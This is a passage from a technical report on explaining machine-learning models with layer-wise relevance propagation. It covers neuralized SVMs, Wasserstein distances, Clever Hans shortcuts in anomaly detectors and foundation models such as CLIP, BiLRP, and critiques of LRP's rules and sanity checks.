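Bley and colleagues tested their method on an SVM that classified about 4,900 white wines by quality from chemical measurements. An earlier study's sensitivity analysis had shown which measurements mattered, but not whether they raised or lowered the predicted quality. With a very small $\gamma$, the relevance of each measurement was nearly linear in its value. With $\gamma = 0.2$, moderate amounts of sugar contributed to a higher predicted quality, and more extreme amounts contributed less. This pattern held in wines low in chloride, but in wines high in chloride, more sugar steadily lowered the predicted quality.

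The researchers suggest that sugar makes salty wines taste saltier. This is reasonable, but the relevance scores only show a pattern the SVM learned from correlated measurements, and nobody tested the hypothesis by varying the sugar in a wine.

Their other application is a regression that predicts a molecule's dipole moment, which measures how unevenly its electric charge is spread. Kernel ridge regression predicts it with a weighted sum of Gaussians, so the same network applies if the sign of each weight replaces the class label. The researchers trained models on two groups of molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements, and described the arrangements in two ways. For the molecules they show, both descriptions led to high relevance around oxygen atoms at the edge, which fits basic chemistry. But the model trained on lists of distances between atoms relied on long distances, while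 the one trained on a matrix of electrical repulsions relied on short distances between heavier atoms.

Losing the original score matters more in regression. In *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) argue that an explanation of a predicted quantity should use the same unit as the quantity and start from a reference value that the user chooses. Suppose two bidders at an auction offer 1,100 and 900. Each deserves about half the credit for the selling price relative to zero, but the higher bidder deserves all the credit for the extra 100 above the seller's base price of 1,000.

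They also warn against explaining only whether the price exceeds 1,000, because many functions share that boundary and most of them give the wrong price elsewhere. The warning applies to the dipole network, even though Klaus-Robert Müller and Grégoire Montavon worked on both papers. Its relevance scores split up the logarithm of a ratio, so they are not amounts of dipole moment. The published formula has no constant term, so the boundary is at a predicted dipole moment of zero. Zero is an odd boundary for a quantity that cannot be negative, and subtracting a typical value first would give a more useful one.

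Letzgus and colleagues propose a different kind of rewriting for neural networks. They rebuild the last layers, without retraining, so that the network outputs the prediction minus the reference value, which keeps both the unit and the amount.

### Distances between data sets

A rewriting can also keep the exact value. Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable*, applied the approach to a measure of how far apart two data sets are. The Wasserstein distance is based on the cheapest way to move the points of one data set onto those of the other. Write $c_{kl}$ for the fraction of the total that moves from point $x_k$ to point $y_l$ in the cheapest plan. In the most common version, the network is

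$$z_{kl} = \lVert x_k - y_l \rVert, \qquad W = \Big( \sum_{k,l} c_{kl}\, z_{kl}^2 \Big)^{1/2}.$$

Finding the plan requires solving an optimisation problem, which no simple network reproduces. Naumann and colleagues therefore compute the plan first and hold it fixed, much as LRP holds attention weights fixed in a transformer. They then assign relevance to each pair of points in proportion to $c_{kl}\, z_{kl}^2$, and divide each pair's relevance among the features in proportion to their squared differences.

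For example, suppose one data set consists of (0, 0) and (10, 10) and the other of (4, 0) and (11, 11). The transport plan with the smallest total squared distance moves each point to its nearest neighbour in the other set, and the distance between the data sets is $\sqrt{(16 + 2)/2} = 3$. The pair that is 4 apart contributes 2.67 and the other pair 0.33. The first feature contributes 2.83 and the second 0.17, which also add up to 3.

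The researchers tested the method on six data sets with five versions of the distance, measuring how the distance changed as they kept or excluded the highest-ranked features. To two decimals, the method scored highest or tied for highest in 29 of the 30 cases. Simpler methods were nearly as good for the most common versions. Its advantage was larger for versions that give extra weight to the largest movements or to the largest single feature difference.

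Another test used sensor readings taken at two times of day, without the information about which readings came from the same day. The method had to recover how much each sensor's reading had changed. On appliance data with a six-hour gap, its scores had a similarity of 0.81 to the true changes, compared with 0.54 for comparing averages. Explaining a linear classifier trained to tell the two times apart did much worse, at 0.34 or less. The direction that best separates two groups can differ from the direction in which the points moved, a mismatch that also arises with suppressor variables.

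On electricity data, however, the method reached only 0.88, below the 0.94 reached by giving every feature the same score. Replacing the optimal plan with one that pairs every point equally with every other raised the result to 0.98. The propagation rules were the same in both cases, so the error came from the optimal plan, which matched the readings differently from how they had actually changed.

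Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet extended their exact Shapley values to a similar problem, explaining the maximum mean discrepancy, which uses a kernel to compare data sets. In a test with 20 variables, the ten that differed between the data sets received positive scores and the ten with identical distributions received negative ones. The Wasserstein method never produces negative scores, because adding a feature can't reduce the Wasserstein distance between two data sets.

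## What the explanations revealed about anomaly detectors and learned representations

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's gestures. In machine learning, the Clever Hans effect is when a model gives right answers for the wrong reasons, like the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag. The tag also appeared in the test images, so test accuracy stayed high.

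The effect is harder to notice without labels. Researchers usually test an anomaly detector on a set of known anomalies, which cannot include every kind of anomaly. A representation, the list of numbers a network uses to summarise an input, has no correct value to test against. Developers may build many classifiers on one representation, and each can inherit its flaws. According to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, published by the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, widely reused models become a single point of failure.

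### Comparing relevance with marked defects

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann and colleagues compared kernel density estimation, an autoencoder and a deep one-class model on two datasets with known anomalies. MVTec contains photographs of 15 kinds of industrial product and material, with defects outlined by hand, and MNIST-C contains handwritten digits altered in 15 ways.

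All three detectors measure distances, so the researchers could divide each anomaly score among squared differences, much as for the one-class SVM. In the deep model, the differences are between learned features, and LRP propagates their relevance back to the pixels.

The researchers then calculated

$$\text{Clever Hans score} = \text{detection accuracy} - \text{explanation accuracy}.$$

Detection accuracy is the probability that an anomalous image gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one (the area under the ROC curve). Explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the relevance map and the marked defect, which is 0 if they do not overlap and 1 if they match. These are the highest Clever Hans scores for each detector on MVTec, in percent:

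| Detector | Product | Detection accuracy | Explanation accuracy | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density estimation | Wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| Deep one-class model | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 20.4 | 76.0 |

In one photograph of wood, the density model gave far more relevance to the grain than to the small holes that were the defect. The autoencoder flagged a bottle with a large contamination at its centre, but the relevance fell on fine details around the edge. For an open zipper, the deep model's relevance fell mostly on the border between the fabric and the white background.

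A detector can get a high Clever Hans score without using the wrong pixels. If the relevance evenly covers a quarter of a defect and nothing else, the cosine similarity is 0.5, so even a perfect detector would score 50. The individual images are better evidence of a flaw, although the researchers picked them from the categories with the highest scores.

### Flaws in the detectors' structure

Kauffmann and colleagues trace these errors to the structure of the detectors. In data with many dimensions, a point tends to be about equally far from all the training points. The soft minimum in the density model then behaves like an average, and the score becomes approximately

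$$o(x) \approx \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2 + \text{constant},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the training data. Averaging many pieces of wood blurs out the grain, so the grain of any single piece counts as a deviation. The results on digits fit this account. The density model's detection accuracy was only 8% for two kinds of blur, so it nearly always scored blurred digits as more typical than clear ones. An average digit is itself blurred.

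The autoencoder fails when an unusual input leads to a reconstruction that is also unlike the training data. The difference between the input and its reconstruction may then have little to do with the anomaly. The deep model's features ignore some variation in the input, which is useful for classification but can hide a defect.

As a partial remedy, the researchers rescaled the three anomaly scores to a common mean and variance and averaged them. The combined detector had a lower Clever Hans score than the deep model but also lower detection accuracy. They ranked it first overall on the two measures together. They expected it to generalise better, but did not test it under changed conditions.

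### BiLRP: relevance for pairs of features

Representations need a different kind of explanation. A common way to study one is to ask which inputs it makes similar. If a network turns an input $x$ into $h$ numbers $\phi_1(x), \dots, \phi_h(x)$, the similarity of two inputs is often the dot product

$$y(x, x') = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \phi_m(x)\, \phi_m(x').$$

A feature of one image can raise this score only in combination with features of the other. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, therefore assign relevance to pairs of features, one from each input. Their method, BiLRP, runs LRP once for every number in each representation and combines the results:

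$$R_{ii'} = \sum_{m=1}^{h} R_i^{(m)}(x)\, R_{i'}^{(m)}(x').$$

Here $R_i^{(m)}(x)$ is the relevance of feature $i$ when LRP starts from $\phi_m(x)$. If each LRP run conserves relevance, the pair scores add up to the similarity score.

For example, take $\phi_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $\phi_2 = 2x_2$, with inputs $x = (1, 2)$ and $x' = (2, 1)$. Their representations are (3, 4) and (3, 2), so the similarity is $9 + 8 = 17$. The proportional rule gives these scores:

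| | First feature of $x'$ | Second feature of $x'$ |
|---|---|---|
| First feature of $x$ | 2 | 1 |
| Second feature of $x$ | 4 | 10 |

The two inputs are similar mainly because of their second features. If the inputs were X-rays, and the first features measured the lungs and the second measured printed text, their similarity would come mostly from the text.

BiLRP needs $2h$ backward passes for each pair of inputs. On VGG-16, Eberle and colleagues reduced this to 200 by projecting the representation onto 100 random directions.

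One test of BiLRP used a network trained to count the matches between two sequences of six digits, so the correct pairs were known. The gamma rule with $\gamma = 0.09$ recovered these pairs better than the proportional rule, which added spurious negative contributions.

When the researchers compared faces using VGG-16's last layer before the classifier, only the eyes or nose received much relevance, whereas an intermediate layer matched more of the face. These explanations led them to suspect that the last layer had lost information needed to identify people. They tested this on one collection of faces, where a linear classifier was right 62% of the time with the intermediate layer and 19% with the last one.

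BiLRP also showed that one measure of VGG-16's robustness to movement was misleading. In the last layer's representations, nearby frames of sports videos were four times as similar as frames picked from the whole collection, which suggested that the network recognised athletes as they moved. But part of the similarity came from objects that stayed still, such as a corner flag behind a footballer.

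The method also works outside image networks. According to *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), Vasileiou and Eberle have applied it to networks that compare texts.

### Text in chest X-rays

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, applied BiLRP to foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, but the figures below are from the preprint.

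The first case was PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. CLIP learns by matching images with their captions. The researchers trained a linear SVM on PubMedCLIP's representations to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. To imitate the shortage of data early in the pandemic, they merged a small collection from GitHub with older images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH):

| Source | Training, positive | Training, negative | Test, positive | Test, negative |
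|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 272 | 168 | 70 | 25 |
| NIH | 0 | 2,552 | 0 | 45 |

The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and negative images, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly. On the GitHub images, its balanced accuracy was only 75.2%, and it classified 40% of the negative images as positive. That is about ten images, so the rate is imprecise.

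BiLRP attributed the similarity between COVID-positive X-rays to text printed on both images, not to the lungs. This reliance on text can carry over directly to the SVM because its score is a weighted sum of similarities to training images. LRP confirmed that the SVM used such markings for both classes. Evidence for a negative result came mainly from markings in the upper right corner. The negative GitHub images did not have the same markings as the NIH ones, which may explain the false alarms.

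The preprint reports no test in which the researchers removed the text and measured accuracy again, but other work makes their account more plausible. According to *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), Haynes and colleagues found that covering the lungs did not reduce the accuracy of some COVID-19 classifiers.

### Logos on trucks and people with fish

The researchers also tested general image models. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn without captions, by giving similar representations to altered versions of the same picture, such as different crops. The researchers compared them with a supervised network, trained on labelled images. A linear classifier on top of each model had to distinguish 8 kinds of truck or 16 kinds of fish.

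To judge two pictures of garbage trucks similar, CLIP relied on a logo in the lower left corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the trucks. For pictures of people holding fish, all three models relied on the people, and CLIP mainly on their faces. The supervised network relied on the fish.

To test whether this mattered, the researchers added a similar logo to every truck image. For the fish, they tested images with and without people separately. In the group with people, they reweighted the classes so that a person's presence no longer predicted the species. The table shows accuracy in percent.

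| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The truck result is convincing because the logo was the only change, and only CLIP lost much accuracy. With the logo added, 55.1% of CLIP's errors were trucks misclassified as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other models.

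The fish accuracies are less clear, because only Barlow Twins had particular trouble with images containing people. SimCLR did about equally badly with and without people, and the supervised network did worse without them. The kinds of error are stronger evidence. For SimCLR and Barlow Twins, more than 70% of the errors were misclassifications as one of the six species that people most often hold in the training images, compared with 55.4% for the supervised network.

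### Explaining anomalies by frequency

The 2024 study used a simple anomaly detector called D2Neighbors. Like the rewritten density model, it scores an image by a soft minimum of its squared distances to the training images.

The researchers chose five MVTec categories on which this detector did well: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. Most of the relevance fell on the defects, but some was scattered over the background. Pixel scores could not show what the background contributed.

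The researchers therefore added a virtual layer, which converts the image into another form and back again without changing the detector's output. They used the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns $v_k$, from smooth shading to fine detail. If $R_j$ is the relevance of training image $u_j$, then pixel $i$ and frequency $k$ together receive

$$R_{ik} = \sum_j \frac{(x_i - u_{j,i})\; v_{k,i}\; v_k^\top (x - u_j)}{\lVert x - u_j \rVert^2}\; R_j.$$

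If a two-pixel image differs from the only training image by (3, 1), the squared distance between them is 10. One wave pattern measures overall brightness and the other the contrast between the pixels.

| | Brightness | Contrast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Second pixel | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The row totals are the usual pixel scores, and the column totals explain the same distance by frequency.

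On the MVTec images, the defects appeared mostly in the middle frequencies. The background relevance came mainly from the high frequencies, which contained details such as wood grain, specks on pills and toothbrush bristles. This suggested that the detector would respond badly to a change in fine detail.

The researchers tested this by changing how they shrank the photographs. The original method, nearest-neighbour resizing, keeps single pixels and leaves the images grainy. The new method smooths the images through antialiasing, which removed the fine noise and lowered every anomaly score. As a result, the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%, and the detector's average F1 score, which combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.92 to 0.80.

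F1 fell most for wood, from 0.93 to 0.67. A version of the detector that adds up absolute differences instead of squares fell from an average of 0.93 to 0.74. Squaring gives more weight to a few large differences, so scattered noise matters less. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares features from a trained network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

Some of this loss may come from keeping the old alarm threshold. If all scores fall by a similar amount, defects can drop below it even though they still score higher than normal products. Resetting the threshold might then recover some accuracy, but the study did not report this.

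### The learning method or the data?

In both studies, Kauffmann and colleagues argue that unsupervised Clever Hans effects come less from the data than from the model and the way it learns. The argument is strongest for the anomaly detectors. D2Neighbors uses squared pixel distances, so differences in wood grain add to the distance no matter how many pieces of wood it has for comparison. Supervised training can teach a network to ignore such detail, but D2Neighbors cannot learn to do so.

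The X-ray data also contributed, because every NIH image was negative, which made an image's source a strong clue to its diagnosis. Labeling every GitHub image positive and every NIH image negative would correctly classify all the positive training images and 94% of the negative ones. A supervised network could have learned the same shortcut.

CLIP's sensitivity to text depends on both its training method and its training data. Matching images to captions rewards a model for reading any text in the image that the caption repeats, while cropping rewards SimCLR and Barlow Twins for recognising a large central object such as a person. But comparing CLIP with the other two does not isolate the effect of the training method, because CLIP was also trained on different data.

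In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) kept the training method the same and changed the data. In LAION-2B, a popular collection of about two billion captioned images, 54.6% of the images contained text, which the captions often repeated. The researchers trained CLIP models on 12 million images at a time and tested them on ImageNet, a standard set of object categories. One version was 40.9% accurate after training on images without text, 36.0% after training on a random selection and 12.9% after training on images that all contained text. But the models trained on images with text were the best at matching pictures of words to the words themselves. How much the same method relies on text therefore depends heavily on the training data.

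It is also unclear what counts as a wrong reason when a model has no fixed task. Two images with the same logo are similar in one respect. Relying on that similarity is a flaw only when someone uses the model to distinguish trucks, and it would be useful for finding pictures of a brand.

### Repairs

Kauffmann and colleagues repaired the unsupervised models so that developers would not need to correct every classifier built on them. In an early layer of CLIP, they removed the units that responded most strongly to text. For the anomaly detectors, they blurred all images during both training and use.

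| Model and measure | Original data, before repair | Changed data, before repair | Original data, after repair | Changed data, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP on trucks, accuracy | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| D2Neighbors, F1 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore, F1 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The CLIP repair removed five feature maps, each showing where in the image a unit responds. Removing ten worked about as well, but removing twenty lowered accuracy to 81.2%, whether or not the images contained logos.

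These are large improvements for small changes, but the researchers tested each repair on the same problem that had prompted it. Blurring might hide a hairline crack, and removing text detectors could harm tasks that involve reading. Lin and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in BLIP, a related model. When trained on images without text instead of only images with text, BLIP answered ordinary questions about pictures more accurately (71.2% versus 68.9%) but questions about written text less accurately (13.7% versus 19.1%).

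### What accuracy by subgroup would have missed

Finding the 40% false-positive rate without BiLRP would have required a diagnostic task, labels and a record of each X-ray's source. BiLRP needed none of these to show that PubMedCLIP was matching text. Accuracy alone would not have identified the text as a likely cause or shown which part of CLIP to repair. The frequency explanation pointed to a weakness before the researchers had any images from the new resizing method.

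A person still had to judge the explanations, because LRP cannot determine that a printed label is irrelevant to a lung disease or that fine grain is not a defect. Someone also had to choose which pairs of images to inspect, and a few striking pairs do not show how common a problem is.

Newer methods may help with this choice. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) examines pictures of cars in which the background and a nearby object are misleading clues to the class. The pairs from different classes that the model rated most similar nearly always shared one of these clues. Such pairs would be a good place to start looking, even for someone who doesn't know the clue in advance. *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) describes similarity in terms of learned concepts and combines the explanations of many pairs,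 so a person need not inspect every pair separately.

Heatmaps can also suggest a Clever Hans effect where none exists. In *Feature salience*, Clark and colleagues trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs. In one version of the training data a watermark appeared mostly on dogs, in another it was equally common on both, and in a third it was absent. In all three cases, two versions of LRP and three other explanation methods gave the watermarked area of a test image about twice the average importance. Whether the watermark had been a useful clue or merely common explained at most 3% of the variation in importance. A prominent mark on a heatmap is therefore weak evidence that a model learned a shortcut.

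This objection is weaker for the trucks. The logo was equally visible to every model, but only CLIP gave it much relevance, and only CLIP lost much accuracy when the researchers added it elsewhere. The objection applies more strongly to the X-ray finding, which has no such test.

### Hospital differences in tissue images

The concern about shared representations has since led to work on pathology, where foundation models summarise microscope images of tissue. Hospitals use different stains and scanners, which can reveal where an image came from. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) argues, much as Kauffmann and colleagues did, that training without labels rewards a model for capturing any recurring pattern, whether biological or technical.

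*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that all ten models tested strongly encoded which hospital an image came from. Biological features outweighed this information in only one model, and only slightly. When classifiers built on these models confused two types of cancer, it was often because the image resembled images of another type from the same hospital.

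According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues found that none of 20 models was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to do better, which suggests that the training method alone does not determine robustness. Correcting both the staining in the images and the finished representations still left classifiers less accurate at some hospitals.

*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) follows the problem from small patches of tissue to predictions for whole slides. Accuracy generally fell as the link between hospital and diagnosis in the data became stronger. The two most robust models were trained on images paired with text, as CLIP was, so this kind of training does not always make a model more vulnerable.

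Researchers are now also trying to repair these models directly. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes further training for ten of them, and *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that such training can improve robustness and performance on later tasks.

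## How much an explanation depends on the chosen rewriting and rules

Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argued in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that such networks should always receive the same explanation, a requirement they called implementation invariance. LRP can violate it because it passes relevance through a network's internal steps, and different steps can compute the same function. The researchers worried that two training runs might produce different weights but the same function, and that the explanations would then differ for no good reason.

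The criticism is harder to answer for clustering models, anomaly detectors and SVMs, because the person explaining the model rewrites it as a network and could have rewritten it differently.

### One function, two networks

Sundararajan and colleagues compared two small networks, where ReLU($z$) stands for $\max(0, z)$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f(x) &= \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \\
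g(x) &= \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The two networks differ only in where they subtract 1. This changes the inner values when $x_1$ is below 1, but both outputs are then zero. At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, both return 1.

| Method | Scores in network $f$ | Scores in network $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, with no share for the bias | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
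| LRP, with a share for the bias | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |

In $f$, the output unit receives 3 and −1 from the inputs. These add up to 2, so a rule that assigns no relevance to the bias splits the relevance of 1 into 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, the output unit receives 2 and −1, which already add up to 1.

The usual form of the proportional rule assigns the bias its share of the relevance. It gives both networks the same explanation because, on ReLU networks, it equals gradient × input, and the gradient depends only on the function the network computes. The drawback is that the feature scores add up to 2 instead of 1.

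Other rules can more easily assign relevance to inputs that have no effect. Suppose a network returns $x_1$, and we add two hidden units that both compute $9x_2$, one with an output weight of 1 and the other with −1. The two units cancel, so $x_2$ still has no effect. With both inputs at 1, the positive-only rule ignores the negative unit and divides the relevance between contributions of 1 and 9, which gives $x_1$ a score of 0.1 and $x_2$ a score of 0.9. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) does the same with the image network VGG-19. An extra layer with cancelling contributions moved nearly all the relevance to parts of the image that could not influence the output.

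The relevance scores for a product can also depend on how its factors are grouped. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with a value of 24, where the relevance of each product is split equally between its two factors, as in AttnLRP. The scores for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$. The paper reports the same dependence in linear attention layers, which leave out the softmax.

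### When the explainer builds the network

Suppose a point at (1, 1) belongs to a k-means cluster with its centroid at (0, 0), and the only other centroid is at (0, 4). The squared distances are 2 and 10, so the cluster score, which is their difference, is 8. Both centroids have the same value for the first feature, so that feature cannot affect the score.

One possible network computes the two distances and subtracts them. Another is the single linear unit $16 - 8x_2$. The first network distributes each distance's relevance among the features in proportion to their squared differences.

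| Network | Rule | First feature | Second feature | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances | Proportional | 0 | 8 | – |
| Distances | Positive-only | 0.8 | 7.2 | – |
| Linear unit | Reference point at the origin | 0 | −8 | 16 |
| Linear unit | Reference point at the midpoint | 0 | 8 | 0 |

An explanation depends on the rewriting and the rule together. Different rewritings of a model as a network can give the same explanation, and a single network can assign a feature a relevance of either 8 or −8, depending on the rule.

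Kauffmann and colleagues defend their choice of network by its structure, because linear units, unlike distance units, respond to particular input directions. The procedure for building the network is also fixed, so the same centroids always produce the same network, regardless of the chance effects of training that worried Sundararajan and colleagues.

A similar remedy for trained networks, called canonization, converts the network into a standard form before LRP is applied. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) recommends it for networks with separate normalisation layers, which can be merged with neighbouring convolutions. *Pruning by Explaining* (2019), which uses LRP to decide which parts of a network to delete, also says canonization may be necessary.

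A standard form makes explanations repeatable but not necessarily correct, since someone could use the distance network just as consistently. For a trained network, one can argue that its internal steps are part of the model and should influence the explanation. This argument is weaker for k-means, because the original algorithm compares distances and never computes the linear units.

The SVM rewriting by Bley and colleagues preserves only the class boundary. The old and new scores are therefore different functions, and even a method that satisfies implementation invariance can explain them differently. The researchers' ablation is a good reason to prefer the new score to the old one, but it does not rule out other scores with the same boundary.

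Methods that ignore the network's structure also involve choices. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the minimum of two inputs, 1 and 3, with zero as the reference value. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the smaller input, while Shapley values assign half to each. The researchers call a preference for either result somewhat subjective. When LRP divides the relevance of a minimum, adjusting its stiffness parameter moves the result between these two answers.

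### What deep Taylor decomposition can justify

Deep Taylor decomposition derives rules mathematically, but this may not settle which rule to choose. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions within which its slopes are constant, so a first-order expansion is guaranteed to be exact only if the reference point lies in the same region as the input. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) proved that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge the region from which the reference point can be chosen.

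They then distinguished two cases. If the reference points stay fixed when a layer's input changes slightly, the whole procedure reduces to

$$R_i = (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x),$$

apart from any relevance left at the reference point. This is gradient × input, measured from the reference point instead of zero. If the reference points move with the input, as they do for the positive-only rule, the result also depends on how fast they move. The theory hardly restricts this, so a suitable choice of reference points could justify any explanation.

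The derivations also assume that a unit's relevance equals its activation times a constant. Sixt and Landgraf note that this can hold only while the reference point stays in the input's region, and that the rules do not ensure that it does. They tested 1,000 random inputs on an untrained three-layer network. For the gamma rule, only 38.7% of the reference points had the same slopes as the input, a necessary condition for lying in the same region. This result disproves a general guarantee, but it does not show how large the errors are in trained networks.

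The criticism affects the derivations in earlier sections to different degrees:

| Derivation | What remains open to criticism |
|---|---|
| Positive-only, squared-weights and gamma rules | The reference point and the constant, at every layer |
| Signal-take-all in an LSTM | The constant, at every time step |
| One-class SVM | The reference points and the constant shares of the support vectors |
| K-means | The midpoint and the constant shares of the rival clusters |

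The choice of reference point matters little for an LSTM gate, because the gate's term is zero at every permitted point. But the derivation covers only one product at a time. Sixt and Landgraf show that with smooth functions such as $\tanh$, a full recursive expansion accumulates higher derivatives with each layer, of which an unrolled LSTM has many.

The linear units of k-means have a single region, so their expansion is exact anywhere. In the worked example for the one-class SVM, however, the nearer support vector's share changes from 92% at the point being explained to 62% at the reference point, which is the support vector itself. One-Class DTD uses 92% throughout.

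A derivation of this kind is therefore weak evidence for a rule, but that doesn't mean the rules produce bad explanations. Xiong and colleagues still cite deep Taylor decomposition as LRP's mathematical justification in their work on the normalized relevance measure.

### Rules that lose information from later layers

A more serious problem is that, in deep networks, some rules produce heatmaps that barely depend on the class being explained. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, used the positive-only rule to explain the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for the same photograph and got almost identical heatmaps.

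The cause is repeated averaging. Under the positive-only rule, each unit divides its relevance among the units below it in non-negative fractions. Suppose every layer has a left and a right unit. The left unit sends 70% of its relevance to the left unit below and 30% to the right, while the right unit sends 40% to the left and 60% to the right. The table shows how much relevance reaches the left unit when the explanation starts from each of two classes.

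| Layers passed | Starting from the left class | Starting from the right class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 61% | 52% |
| 5 | 57.2% | 57.0% |

After five layers, the starting class hardly matters. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, long products of non-negative matrices converge towards a matrix whose output has the same direction for any starting vector. They started the backward pass from random relevance vectors and compared the directions of the results. In a network with only six layers, the median cosine similarity under the positive-only rule was above 0.999999, where 1 means the same direction.

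The proportional rule and DeepLIFT did not converge, because they let positive and negative relevance interact. PatternAttribution did converge, despite its advantage on suppressor variables. Using the proportional rule in the last layers of VGG-16 and alpha-beta rules in the convolutional layers helped only partly, because the later layers could strengthen or weaken whole areas of a heatmap but not change the details within them. This mixture did not solve the problem on the deeper ResNet-50.

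A neuralized k-means model or one-class SVM has too few layers for this kind of convergence. The finding matters when LRP continues into a deep network, as it does for deep k-means, deep one-class models and BiLRP. The rules in the lower layers then determine whether information is preserved.

An unrolled LSTM is also deep. Sixt and colleagues expect positive-only rules to converge there too, but the LSTM studies in this report used rules that keep negative relevance.

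### Randomisation tests

A simple way to detect such failures is to damage the model and see whether the explanation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two versions:

- The parameter test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down.
- The data test trains a new network on randomly permuted labels and compares its explanations with those of the original.

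Plain gradients changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, barely changed in the parameter test. Heatmaps from gradient × input and integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the originals. A person looking only at the outline could mistake the explanation of a broken network for a good one.

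*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) objects to ranking explanation methods by how much their heatmaps change under top-down randomization. The team included several of LRP's developers. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did poorly on this measure but outperformed gradient methods in a feature-removal test. They gave two reasons for the mismatch.

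If heatmaps score higher for being dissimilar, noise gets an excellent score, because two unrelated random heatmaps are about as dissimilar as possible. A method therefore improves its score by adding noise to its explanations.

Some similarity between the heatmaps is also correct, because random weights near the output leave much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no random weights above them can make the grass relevant. Large activations tend to stay influential too. The researchers prove that if every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as every activation in another group of equal size, the smaller ones have only about a 3% chance of outweighing the larger ones in a randomly weighted unit.

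Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change with the model, and recommend the randomisation test only as a pass-or-fail check. This is reasonable, but it does not justify the positive-only rule in deep networks. The rule's heatmaps stayed almost the same even when a different class was explained, which involves no randomisation.

Later work has tried to repair the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed on images that combined two objects, only one of which determined the label. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes one version that averages out noise and another that avoids biased measures of similarity. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) suggests that heatmaps from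 modified backward passes show which input information a network used rather than scoring the inputs. If so, one should not read their values as amounts.

Tests that randomise weights or permute labels are of little use for shallow neuralized models. The pooling layers have no trained weights to randomise, and the centroids or support vectors appear directly in the formula for the relevance scores. There are also no labels to permute. The closest equivalent to permuting labels would be to shuffle each feature's values separately across the data set, which destroys the relations between features that the model could learn.

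### Choosing rules by removing features

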